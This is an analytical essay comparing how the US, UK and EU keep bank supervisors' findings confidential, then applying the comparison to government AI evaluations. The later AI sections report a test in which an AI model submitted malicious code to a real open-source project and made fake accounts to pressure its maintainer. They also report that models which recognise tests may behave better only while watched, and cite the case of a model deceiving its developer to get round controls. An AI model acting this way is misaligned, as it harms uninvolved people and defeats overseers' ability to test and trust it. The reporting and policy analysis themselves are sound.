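Suppose four banks each owe their depositors 90. Their loans will turn out to be worth 120, 100, 100 and 80, but none of them knows which value its own loans will have. A bank that ends up with 80 will fail, so they agree to share their gains and losses equally. Each then has 100, and all four survive. If an examiner publishes the four values before they agree, the bank with 120 has no reason to share, and the bank with 80 fails.

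Now suppose a recession changes the values to 120, 80, 80 and 40. The average is 80, so all four banks would fail if they shared equally, and they won't agree to it. Without sharing, only the bank with 120 survives. But if the examiner names only the weakest bank, the other three average 93 and can survive by sharing among themselves.

| Number of banks that survive | Examiner publishes nothing | Examiner names only the weakest | Examiner publishes every value |
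|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Recession | 1 | 3 | 1 |

*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2015) finds the same pattern in a much more general model, where no disclosure is best in normal times and partial disclosure is best in bad times. The 2018 version sets out conditions under which the best policy is full disclosure, no disclosure, or a cutoff that separates stronger banks from weaker ones.

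The example works because the banks know no more about themselves than about each other. Real banks know a lot about their own loans, and a bank that expects to do badly will be more eager to share risk than one that expects to do well, so the arrangement may break down even if an examiner publishes nothing. The theory fits banks' exposure to an unpredictable shock better than it fits a finding that a bank has careless managers or an insecure database.

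The other theory concerns what a bank tells its examiners. *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008), by Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, expresses the argument from candour as a calculation by a bank manager, who can report a problem she knows of or hide it. Suppose that reporting it means dealing with the supervisor, which takes up time worth 2 to the bank. If she hides it, examiners have a 30% chance of finding out and imposing a penalty of 10, so the expected penalty is 3. She reports the problem because 3 is more than 2.

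If the agency publishes its findings, the market's reaction costs the bank another 4 whenever a problem comes to light. Reporting the problem now costs 6. Hiding it costs 14 if it is discovered, and with a 30% chance of discovery the expected cost is 4.2, so the banker keeps quiet. The agency then loses information about weak banks, which face the harshest market reaction and which examiners most need to know about.

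Mehran and Spatt reply that the agency should increase the penalty. In this example, a penalty above 16 would make honesty worthwhile again. They also object that Prescott's analysis leaves out any benefit from market discipline. Both points are fair, but a penalty works only if the agency can prove that the manager hid something. That is feasible if she falsified a record, but much harder if she only failed to mention that a large borrower seemed worried. The argument from candour is mostly about warnings of that second kind.

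### How well the arguments for secrecy hold up

The evidence is against the broad form of the argument that publication causes bank runs. American regulators have published thousands of enforcement orders since 1989, including many against banks that they thought might fail, and the studies found withdrawals by uninsured depositors but no wave of runs. These orders, which include cease-and-desist orders, are worse news than most of what regulators still keep secret, so depositors could probably also cope with the publication of lesser findings, such as a criticism of a bank's record-keeping.

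The argument for secrecy remains much stronger for a bank like SVB. Most of the studies cover banks that depended heavily on insured deposits and could attract more over weeks or months. A bank that relies on large uninsured deposits can lose them in a day, long before it can replace them. Research that Kleymenova and Tomy cite confirms that disclosing banks' emergency borrowing led to withdrawals in the Depression, but few of those depositors had insurance. The law's exception for orders whose publication would seriously threaten a bank seems a better way to handle this danger than keeping every bank's findings secret.

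Mehran and Spatt call the fear of runs "likely a myth" and cite two recent leaks that caused no disturbance. One, in July 2024, revealed that 11 of 22 large banks had a rating of 3 for operational risk and governance. This is weak evidence, because a depositor cannot tell from a count whether to withdraw money from his own bank. The studies of published orders support their view much better.

The candour argument is almost untested, because no study in this literature measures whether bankers tell examiners less when they expect publication. Beyhaghi and colleagues show that examiners learn more when they have closer contact with a bank, but they don't show that secrecy is the reason. Regulators wrote dull, legalistic orders after 1989, which hints that publication makes officials less blunt. But lawyers negotiate the wording of an order, so it is a poor guide to how an examiner would write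 a private report.

Outside researchers have had little chance to do better because they cannot see the reports. Kleymenova and Tomy filed FOIA requests with the FDIC and the National Archives for old enforcement orders, without success. The agencies' own economists could do the work now by counting how often managers volunteer problems that examiners had not found and checking whether the count changes when disclosure rules change.

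The OCC's 25-year rule could open this research to others. A request made in 2027 would cover records from 2002 and earlier, so researchers could compare examination reports from before and after August 1989. The comparison would be imperfect because the law made orders public but left the reports secret, and some of the files may no longer exist. But managers after 1989 knew that what they told an examiner might lead to a public order, and the reports should show whether they became less forthcoming.

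## How the United Kingdom and the European Union do it

Britain and the European Union also keep most of what bank supervisors learn confidential, but neither bases this on the supervisor owning the information. Their laws mainly restrict what supervisors may reveal about banks, whereas the American rules also restrict what banks may reveal about themselves. A British bank still can't speak freely about its supervisor's findings, but the limits come largely from the regulator's policy, and they require the bank to notify the regulator rather than get its permission.

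### What section 348 protects

The UK has two main financial regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 applies to both.

Under that section, information is confidential if it relates to anyone's business or other affairs and a regulator received it while carrying out its functions under the Act. It makes no difference whether the regulator demanded the information or the firm volunteered it. Information that someone has lawfully made public is not confidential, and neither is a summary from which nobody could learn anything about a particular firm or person. The section sets no time limit on confidentiality.

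The regulator needs consent to release confidential information from whoever supplied it and, if different, whoever it concerns. Suppose Alder Creek, the hypothetical bank whose examiners criticised its customer database, were British and gave the PRA its outside security audit. The PRA would need the bank's consent to publish the audit. If a software supplier had written to the PRA about the database, the PRA would need consent from both the supplier and the bank to publish the letter. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, the agency's General Counsel decides whether to release confidential information.

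Section 348 also applies to the regulators' current and former employees, their contractors and experts, and anyone who obtains the information from them "directly or indirectly". A reporter who found a PRA official's copy of the audit on a train would need the same consents to publish it, even though nobody claims that the government owns the audit. She would not need them under section 348 if the bank's lawyer had lost the copy, because the information would not have come from the regulator.

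The FCA justifies the rule with half of the American argument from candour. Its guide *Information we can share* says that a clear restriction encourages firms and others to give the FCA information.

### What supervisors write themselves

Section 348 covers information that a regulator received, not information that it created. The FCA's guide says that the section does not cover the FCA's own opinion on whether a firm is following its rules, or its assessment of how risky the firm's business model is. Examiners' opinions, which are the core of CSI in the United States, therefore have the weakest statutory protection in Britain.

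The distinction matters less than it seems because an opinion often reveals the facts behind it. Someone asked the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, to name seven firms whose advisers had failed to explain how a type of borrowing was linked to later investments. According to the law firm Allen & Overy's note on the case, *Financial Services Authority v Information Commissioner*, the High Court held that section 348 covered the list. Although the regulator had written the list, the names would have disclosed information it had received about each firm's business.

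If section 348 applies, a request under Britain's freedom of information law fails automatically. That law gives an absolute exemption to anything that another law forbids an authority to disclose, so the regulator does not weigh the public interest. The FCA has refused a request on this ground.

Regulators can also keep their own judgements secret as a matter of policy. The Complaints Commissioner's *Complaint against the Prudential Regulation Authority* (2016) dealt with the PRA's decision to let Lloyds Banking Group redeem some of its bonds early. The complainant wanted figures that would explain the decision, including the extra capital, or buffer, that the PRA expected Lloyds to hold. The PRA replied that section 348 protected the financial data Lloyds had supplied. But the size of the buffer was secret only because the PRA had chosen to withhold it, partly to protect financial stability.

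The complainant pointed out that the PRA could have asked Lloyds for consent. The PRA said it had not thought this appropriate, given its policy, and the Commissioner found no grounds to criticise it. A bank's consent removes the legal barrier to publication but doesn't oblige the regulator to publish. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, warned in letters quoted by JD Supra that "regulatory convenience" could combine with firms' commercial interest in secrecy, at the expense of investors, consumers and taxpayers. The Lloyds case lends some support to that warning, because the regulator alone decided how much of its reasoning outsiders could check.

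### The gateways and the criminal offence

A regulator that could never share information without consent could hardly do its job. Section 349 therefore lets the Treasury create exceptions, known as gateways, for disclosures that help someone carry out a public function. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001, which the Treasury has since amended, contain the main ones:

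- A regulator may disclose information to anyone if this helps it carry out its own functions.
- Anyone bound by section 348 may disclose information for a criminal investigation or prosecution, in Britain or abroad.
- They may also disclose it for certain civil proceedings, such as a failed firm's insolvency, the disqualification of its directors, or a case in which the regulator is a party.
- Listed public bodies may receive some kinds of information for listed purposes.

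The first gateway is very broad, and a firm may have little say in how a regulator uses any of the gateways. In a case before the Complaints Commissioner (2017), a firm complained that the FCA had paid too little attention to the firm's position before giving its confidential information to the tax authority and letting the authority use it in legal proceedings. Allen & Overy's *Full disclosure* describes a Commissioner's decision in which a regulator lawfully disclosed information through a gateway without consulting the firm, and the information became public. British banks have more control than American banks over what the regulator publishes, but they don't control what it shares with other parts of government.

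Disclosing information in breach of section 348 is a crime under section 352, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. Someone who receives information through a gateway and breaks the rules on its use can go to prison for up to three months. The defences cover people who neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the information was confidential, and people who took all reasonable precautions.

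Since the Second Circuit's *Blaszczak* decision, an American prosecutor would struggle to treat a leaked finding as stolen property, whereas a British prosecutor only has to show that the information was confidential and that the accused disclosed it without consent or a statutory gateway. If Congress wanted a credible criminal penalty for leaking examination findings, a statute like the British one would work better than treating the findings as property.

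### What a UK bank may disclose

Section 348 does little to restrict what a bank says about itself. The bank is not a regulator or a regulator's agent, and it needs only its own consent to disclose information it supplied about its own affairs. The main limits on what it may say about its supervisor's findings come from the PRA's policies.

The most detailed policy concerns capital, the funding from shareholders and similar investors that absorbs a bank's losses. Every bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. The PRA adds an amount for risks that the standard formula misses, such as a shortfall in the bank's pension scheme. In 2017 the PRA proposed that banks publish the sum of the two, called the total capital requirement.

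The PRA (2026) sets out this expectation in a supervisory statement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A bank should publish the total at the highest level of its UK group and show its auditors the letter in which the PRA sets the requirement. It should treat everything else about the requirement, including how the total breaks down and the size of any buffer the PRA sets on top, as confidential unless the law requires disclosure.

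The buffer is sensitive because it can reflect the PRA's opinion of the managers. If the PRA thinks a bank's risk management or governance is significantly weak, it can increase the buffer until the bank fixes the problem. The increase can be as much as 40% of the part of the total requirement that the bank must meet with common equity, the best-quality capital. A bank with £10 billion of risk-weighted assets and a total requirement of 11% must meet at least 56.25% of that requirement with common equity, or about 6.2% of its risk-weighted assets. The increase could therefore reach about 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, or roughly £250 million. An investor who saw the buffer rise by that much might well guess that the PRA had lost confidence in the managers.

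A bank that wants to show the letter to someone other than its auditors should tell the PRA in advance how, when and why. The statement doesn't require the PRA's approval, although few banks would ignore an objection from their supervisor. If the bank has to tell the market something immediately, notifying the PRA should not delay the announcement.

The PRA's policy handles the conflict between supervisory secrecy and securities law better than the American rules do. In the M&T Bank lawsuit, a federal judge accepted that CSI rules prevented the bank from telling shareholders what its regulators thought. A British bank in the same position could not rely on the PRA's policy, because legal duties to inform the market override it. The PRA leaves the bank to take its own advice on what those duties are.

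### Professional secrecy in the EU

Article 53 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive imposes a duty of "professional secrecy" on bank supervisors. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so each member state writes the duty into its own law.

Article 53 binds everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor, along with auditors and experts acting for it. They may disclose confidential information they receive in their work only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify an individual bank. The duty does not override criminal law. If a bank has gone bankrupt or a court or authority is forcibly winding it up, confidential information may also be used in civil or commercial proceedings, unless it concerns third parties who tried to rescue the bank.

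The article applies to supervisors and does not stop a bank from discussing its own affairs. The EU AI Act's confidentiality article similarly binds authorities that obtain information from companies.

Article 53 does not define "confidential information". In *Baumeister* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a similar provision does not cover everything in a supervisor's file. Ewald Baumeister had lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment company that ran a Ponzi scheme, using new investors' money to pay returns to earlier ones. Insolvency proceedings against Phoenix began in 2005. Baumeister asked Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, for documents from its file on the company, and BaFin refused.

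The court held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it meets two conditions, according to Counsel's *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Baumeister*. The information must not be public, and disclosing it must be likely to harm the interests of whoever supplied it or of third parties, or the proper functioning of the supervisory system. A letter fixing the date of a routine visit would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The American definition of CSI has no harm test, so the letter would be confidential in the United States.

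According to the passage quoted by Courthouse News, the court also said that information that might once have been a business secret must "as a rule" be considered historical and no longer secret after five years. A company can rebut this presumption by showing that the information is still an essential part of its commercial position. For example, a bank could probably protect a seven-year-old formula for pricing loans if it still used the formula, but not a seven-year-old price list.

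The presumption does not cover information that is secret for other reasons, such as supervisors' methods, which could therefore remain confidential after five years. Still, five years is far shorter than the 25 years in the OCC's proposal for releasing old records.

*Baumeister* interprets Article 54 of an earlier directive on investment firms, not the rules for banks. The court left the German judges to decide which of BaFin's documents were confidential. The article on banks uses similar language, so the same test probably applies to bank files. But a bank could argue that harm from disclosure is easier to prove in its case, because depositors can run in a way that an investment firm's clients can't.

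### A depositor's claim against a failed bank

Three months later the court interpreted Article 53 itself. Enzo Buccioni had held a current account at an Italian bank, Banca Network Investimenti, since 2004. After the bank went into compulsory liquidation in 2012, the deposit protection fund repaid only part of his money. In 2015 he asked the Bank of Italy for documents that would help him decide whether to sue the failed bank and the Bank of Italy, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

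Article 53 allows disclosure "in" civil or commercial proceedings, and Buccioni had not started any. The court decided that he did not have to sue first, since he needed the documents to know whether he had a case. But he had to give precise and consistent evidence that the documents were relevant to a claim he could specify, and he could use them only for that claim. The authorities and courts then had to weigh his interest in the documents against the interest in keeping them secret, as the court's press release, *National financial supervisory authorities may have an obligation to disclose information* (2018), explains.

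On the same day, the court ruled in the case of a man whom Luxembourg's regulator had declared no longer trustworthy and made to resign. It held that supervisors may also have to disclose secret information to protect a person's right to a defence.

The weighing in *Buccioni* resembles the American test of good cause for overriding the bank examination privilege, but it allows disclosure of a supervisor's files only after a bank has failed. American judges have ordered the disclosure of findings about banks still in business. Buccioni could, however, ask the supervisor for the files before suing anyone, while an American litigant usually gets examination findings through a lawsuit already under way. An American depositor who requested a closed bank's records under FOIA would face *Gregory v. FDIC*, which kept such records exempt from disclosure even after the bank had closed.

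### What the European Central Bank publishes

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Every year it reviews each bank's business model, governance and risks, and gives the bank a score. It then sets a "Pillar 2 requirement", the capital the bank must hold on top of the standard minimum. Since January 2020 the ECB has published this requirement for individual banks, by name. It publishes the scores only in aggregate. It also recommends, but does not require, a further amount of capital for each bank, and keeps that amount confidential.

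The ECB's published figure probably reveals more about the supervisor's view of a bank than the British total does. The ECB's assessment of governance feeds into that figure, whereas the PRA puts its concerns about weak governance into the secret buffer. A reader can see which banks the ECB treats as riskier than their peers, but not whether a bank has careless managers or a risky loan book.

No run followed the first publication, even though it named banks with high requirements alongside banks with low ones. This is further evidence against the broad claim that depositors panic whenever they learn what a supervisor thinks. It is harder to say whether publication raised weak banks' funding costs or improved their risk management. The pandemic hit financial markets within weeks, and the ECB and governments then intervened heavily to support banks, so changes in funding costs that spring are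 weak evidence of the effect of publication.

### The three systems compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Agency regulations, which claim the findings as agency property | Section 348, a statute; PRA policy for a bank's own disclosures | Article 53, through national laws |
| Whom it binds | The bank, and anyone else who holds CSI | Regulators, their staff and experts, and anyone who gets the information from them | Supervisors' current and former staff, and auditors and experts acting for them |
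| Whose consent releases the information | The agency's | The supplier's and, if different, that of the person concerned | Article 53 gives nobody a general power to release it by consent |
| Expiry | None; the OCC proposes release on request after 25 years, with exceptions | None | Business secrets presumed to lapse after five years |
| Penalty | Fines and removal from banking; prosecution for theft now doubtful | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Set by national law |

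American agencies could adopt some of these rules without giving up confidentiality. Under a test of harm like the one in *Baumeister*, they would release trivial documents. If securities law overrode supervisory secrecy, banks would not have to choose between misleading investors and breaking a regulation.

The British consent rule would be riskier to copy. If American banks could release their examiners' findings by consenting, banks with good ratings would publish them, and people would soon infer that the other banks had bad ones. Britain avoids this partly because section 348 leaves the regulator free to refuse publication, as the PRA did with Lloyds, and partly because the PRA expects banks to keep its buffers confidential. An American agency that gave up its property claim would still need a rule against selective disclosure, which it could base on its ordinary power to regulate banks.

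## Who controls AI evaluation findings today

Governments have no confidentiality rules for AI evaluation findings like those the banking agencies have for supervisory information. Government institutes and independent organisations test many of the most capable models, often before release, to assess what they can do, how well their safeguards work and how they behave. Who may disclose the findings depends on the evaluator's agreement with the developer, on secrecy laws written for other purposes and, in the United States, on instructions from the White House.

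### The American testing centre

The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not supervise companies. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* reports that the institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to get access to their major new models. Both agreements continue in updated form, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

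In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, that staff from other agencies may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement does not specify who may publish the results.

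A developer that voluntarily provides a model for testing can negotiate over publication of the findings, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. The developer may also be free to announce the findings itself. In September 2025, NIST (2025) pointed to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after CAISI's tests. A bank that published a similar post about its examiners' findings would break the rules on confidential supervisory information.

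CAISI's freedom to publish depends on the White House. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

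Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the administration asking it to let CAISI publish again. He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

CAISI published again on 23 July, this time with UK AISI, about Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software in 41 attempts, while the best models succeeded in about 20. The text names Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, but refers to the American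 models only as a group.

Either officials had lifted the pause by then or they had made an exception. In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). So the public can learn some of what CAISI finds, but no rule specifies which findings CAISI will publish. Evaluators can test a publicly available model without special access from its developer, so they have more freedom to publish about models like Kimi K3 than about the unreleased models they study with a developer's help.

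### A framework the public cannot read

The pause followed an executive order that gave other agencies a leading role in testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

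The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. The order makes the government's access subject to "nondisclosure requirements" and lists these alongside protections for intellectual property. The requirements therefore seem meant mainly to stop the government from revealing the developer's secrets, whereas the banking rules mainly stop a bank from revealing the government's confidential information.

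The order is less clear about who decides when to share the assessments. The agencies are to share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share. The phrase more naturally refers to the decision about which models are covered, and on that reading the order doesn't specify who decides about sharing.

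The administration reportedly finished the framework around the start of August and kept it secret. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, which the public cannot download, and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities a model must have to be covered. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that outsiders did not know who the trusted partners were or whether they could include foreign governments. More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, still listed as open questions which models the framework covers and who may read it.

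Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August. It sued on 1 September, asking the court to order release of "the rules by which the federal government now governs" AI (*Complaint*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus found that they disclosed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). That month the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The Information reported in November that the administration had declined to produce the key documents despite the agreement (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

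The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from Cairncross's office. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and its index of the 30 records, all of which the government withheld in full:

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privileged government documents) |
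| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that had also requested the framework, argued in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". This is a good argument against using Exemption 5, which protects an agency's deliberations much more than the policy it finally adopts. It doesn't rule out Exemption 1, because the government can classify a final policy, and judges rarely overrule officials on what would damage national security. A judge could still reasonably ask why each of the seven pages would be dangerous to release. The tests may need to be secret so that nobody can prepare a model for them, but that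 reason hardly applies to a description of who takes part and what they agree to.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, contrasted this secrecy with bank regulation, where outsiders can learn how regulators define a violation. The comparison is fair, because the AI framework keeps both the rules and the results secret, while in banking the examination reports are secret but anyone can read the rules examiners apply, what each rating means, and the confidentiality regulations.

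The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". According to Conner, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A developer that has seen this happen may not want to argue with the government over who can publish a test result.

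### Why Exemption 8 does not apply, and what Exemption 4 protects

The government did not cite Exemption 8, the FOIA exemption for bank examinations, for any of the 30 records, although it was responding for the Treasury among other agencies. The exemption could hardly have applied, because even when courts read it broadly, it covers only reports for agencies that regulate or supervise financial institutions. CAISI does neither, and an AI developer is not a financial institution.

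AI findings can come under the banking rules when they enter bank supervision. On 7 April 2026 the Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve's chair privately briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find software vulnerabilities on a new scale. The meeting produced no written record. Ovais Rehman Shah, a law student, proposed in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Notice & Comment) that regulators give banks a written summary after such meetings and protect it with the bank examination privilege. The privilege would work for the regulators' advice to the banks, but less well for a purely factual account of what the model can do. It would not restrict Anthropic, which announced the model's capabilities on the day of the briefing.

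Exemption 4 is the relevant provision for most unclassified information about a model. It protects trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential" and that the government obtained "from a person", which includes a company.

The Supreme Court made this protection much stronger in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. Since 1974, many courts had allowed agencies to withhold such figures only if disclosure was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm. The newspaper won at trial under that test. The department chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case and won in the Supreme Court.

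The Court held, by six votes to three, that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The majority did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. The other three justices, in an opinion by Justice Breyer, would also have required the agency to show that disclosure would cause genuine harm.

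Suppose a developer lends CAISI an unreleased model and a memo on how it trained the model. CAISI finds that the model breaks into a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, and a reporter requests everything in the file. The memo easily meets the *Argus Leader* test, since developers keep their training methods private and a nondisclosure agreement is an assurance of privacy.

The score of six out of ten is harder to protect from disclosure, because CAISI produced it rather than obtaining it from the developer. In 1999 a federal trial court in Washington held that a health department audit fell outside Exemption 4 because it was the government's own analysis and more than a summary of what the company had supplied. The developer could reply that the score describes a confidential product, and that CAISI could not have measured it without the developer lending the model in confidence.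 No court appears to have decided this question for an AI model. The audit case seems a better guide than the developer's argument, unless the finding reveals something the developer supplied, such as how a safeguard works.

The government's index raises the same problem. It cites Exemption 4 for messages written by officials, on the ground that the officials derived the trusted partners' names from customer lists companies had submitted in confidence. The exemption fits a message that repeats part of such a list, but it fits less well if officials chose the partners themselves, and the order does call for developers to "collaborate with" the government in selecting them.

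Exemption 4 also gives developers some power to stop an agency that wants to publish. Agencies generally have to notify a company before releasing its confidential commercial information, and the company can sue to prevent the release. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. The developer can still publish its own information, and it can publish CAISI's findings if its agreement with CAISI allows it.

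Classification does restrict the developer. If the NSA shows a developer's cleared staff a classified assessment of the company's own model, they cannot publish it. They would be much like bank managers reading a report of examination, except that they could be prosecuted for a leak under laws that do not depend on whether information is property.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute publishes

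Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It has no power to license or block a model, and developers give it early access voluntarily. Since 2024, its stated policy has been to publish selected results while withholding proprietary details, security-sensitive details, and methods that a developer could use to prepare a model for its tests. It has not generally published the terms of its access, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company could ask for changes to a report.

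AISI has become more willing to identify the models it evaluates. In May 2024 it published results for five unnamed models, labelled with colours such as Red and Purple. In 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* named both the model and its developer, and called the model a step up from earlier ones in an area where performance was already improving fast. Developers may well welcome such a finding because it shows how capable their product is.

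AISI's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, is a better example of an adverse finding. From 25 to 28 July, the institute ran cybersecurity exercises with the models' misuse filters off and internet access on. The AI agents acted against "real people and organisations", according to an institute technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported 19 such actions in 122 runs of seven models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

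AISI disclosed all this by 5 August, about a week after the test. It named Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and said neither was on sale in the form it had tested, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026).

In October the institute published a fuller study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often called such an attack harmful when researchers asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested. This makes their lower attack rate less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave better only during the test.

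Anthropic published its own account the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. It noted that the safeguards had been off and the internet connection on, but it did not use this to excuse the model, whose conduct it called "a severe form of dishonesty". In its earlier report on four other incidents, which it had found by searching records of its own evaluations, Anthropic had promised to assess the institute's transcripts separately.

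Readers could therefore compare the evaluator's account of a serious failure with the developer's, which bank supervision almost never allows while a bank is still open. This does not mean that AISI publishes every bad result. The incident was partly the institute's own failure, since its test had reached real people, and at least one outsider had seen the malicious code. A worrying score from a properly isolated test would be much easier to keep secret.

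Section 348, the British secrecy law that protects what banks tell their regulators, does not apply to AISI. Anyone can request an unpublished AISI finding under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The Act absolutely exempts information that a developer supplied in confidence if the developer could sue over its release. Findings that AISI produced itself are more likely to come under the exemptions for commercial interests or national security, which require officials to weigh the public interest before refusing.

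### The European Union's confidentiality article

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, as well as inspections, public security and legal proceedings. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. American banks have been asking their examiners for similar limits.

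Article 78 restricts the authorities but does not stop a developer from discussing its own model. The authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could alert the public to a dangerous model without publishing the whole file.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 details what developers report, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report for each model that poses serious risks, covering their risk assessments, test results and safeguards. The full report is not public. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards.

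Under the Code, signatories should also include available reports from independent evaluators in the Model Report, subject to confidentiality obligations, but in a way that lets the evaluators keep control over publishing them. Submitting a report to the AI Office therefore need not give the developer a veto over its publication. However, the rule does not override a contract in which the evaluator has already accepted such a veto.

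A member of the public can request a Model Report under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. A requester could argue that the public has such an interest in learning that a widely used model failed a safety test, but would probably have to take the Commission to court to get a ruling on that argument.

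### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the clearest American law on who sees an AI developer's own evaluation findings. It covers companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Who can see it in California | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
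| The public | Its safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part |
| The state's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company |

California exempts everything in the second row from its public records law, along with employees' reports about these risks. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents. Developers can redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

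Under SB 53, a bad test result is not necessarily a critical safety incident. For example, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as an incident only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. A developer that discovers the behaviour in such an evaluation should reflect it in the public summary of its risk assessments, where it has much more choice about the wording than in an incident report. However, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

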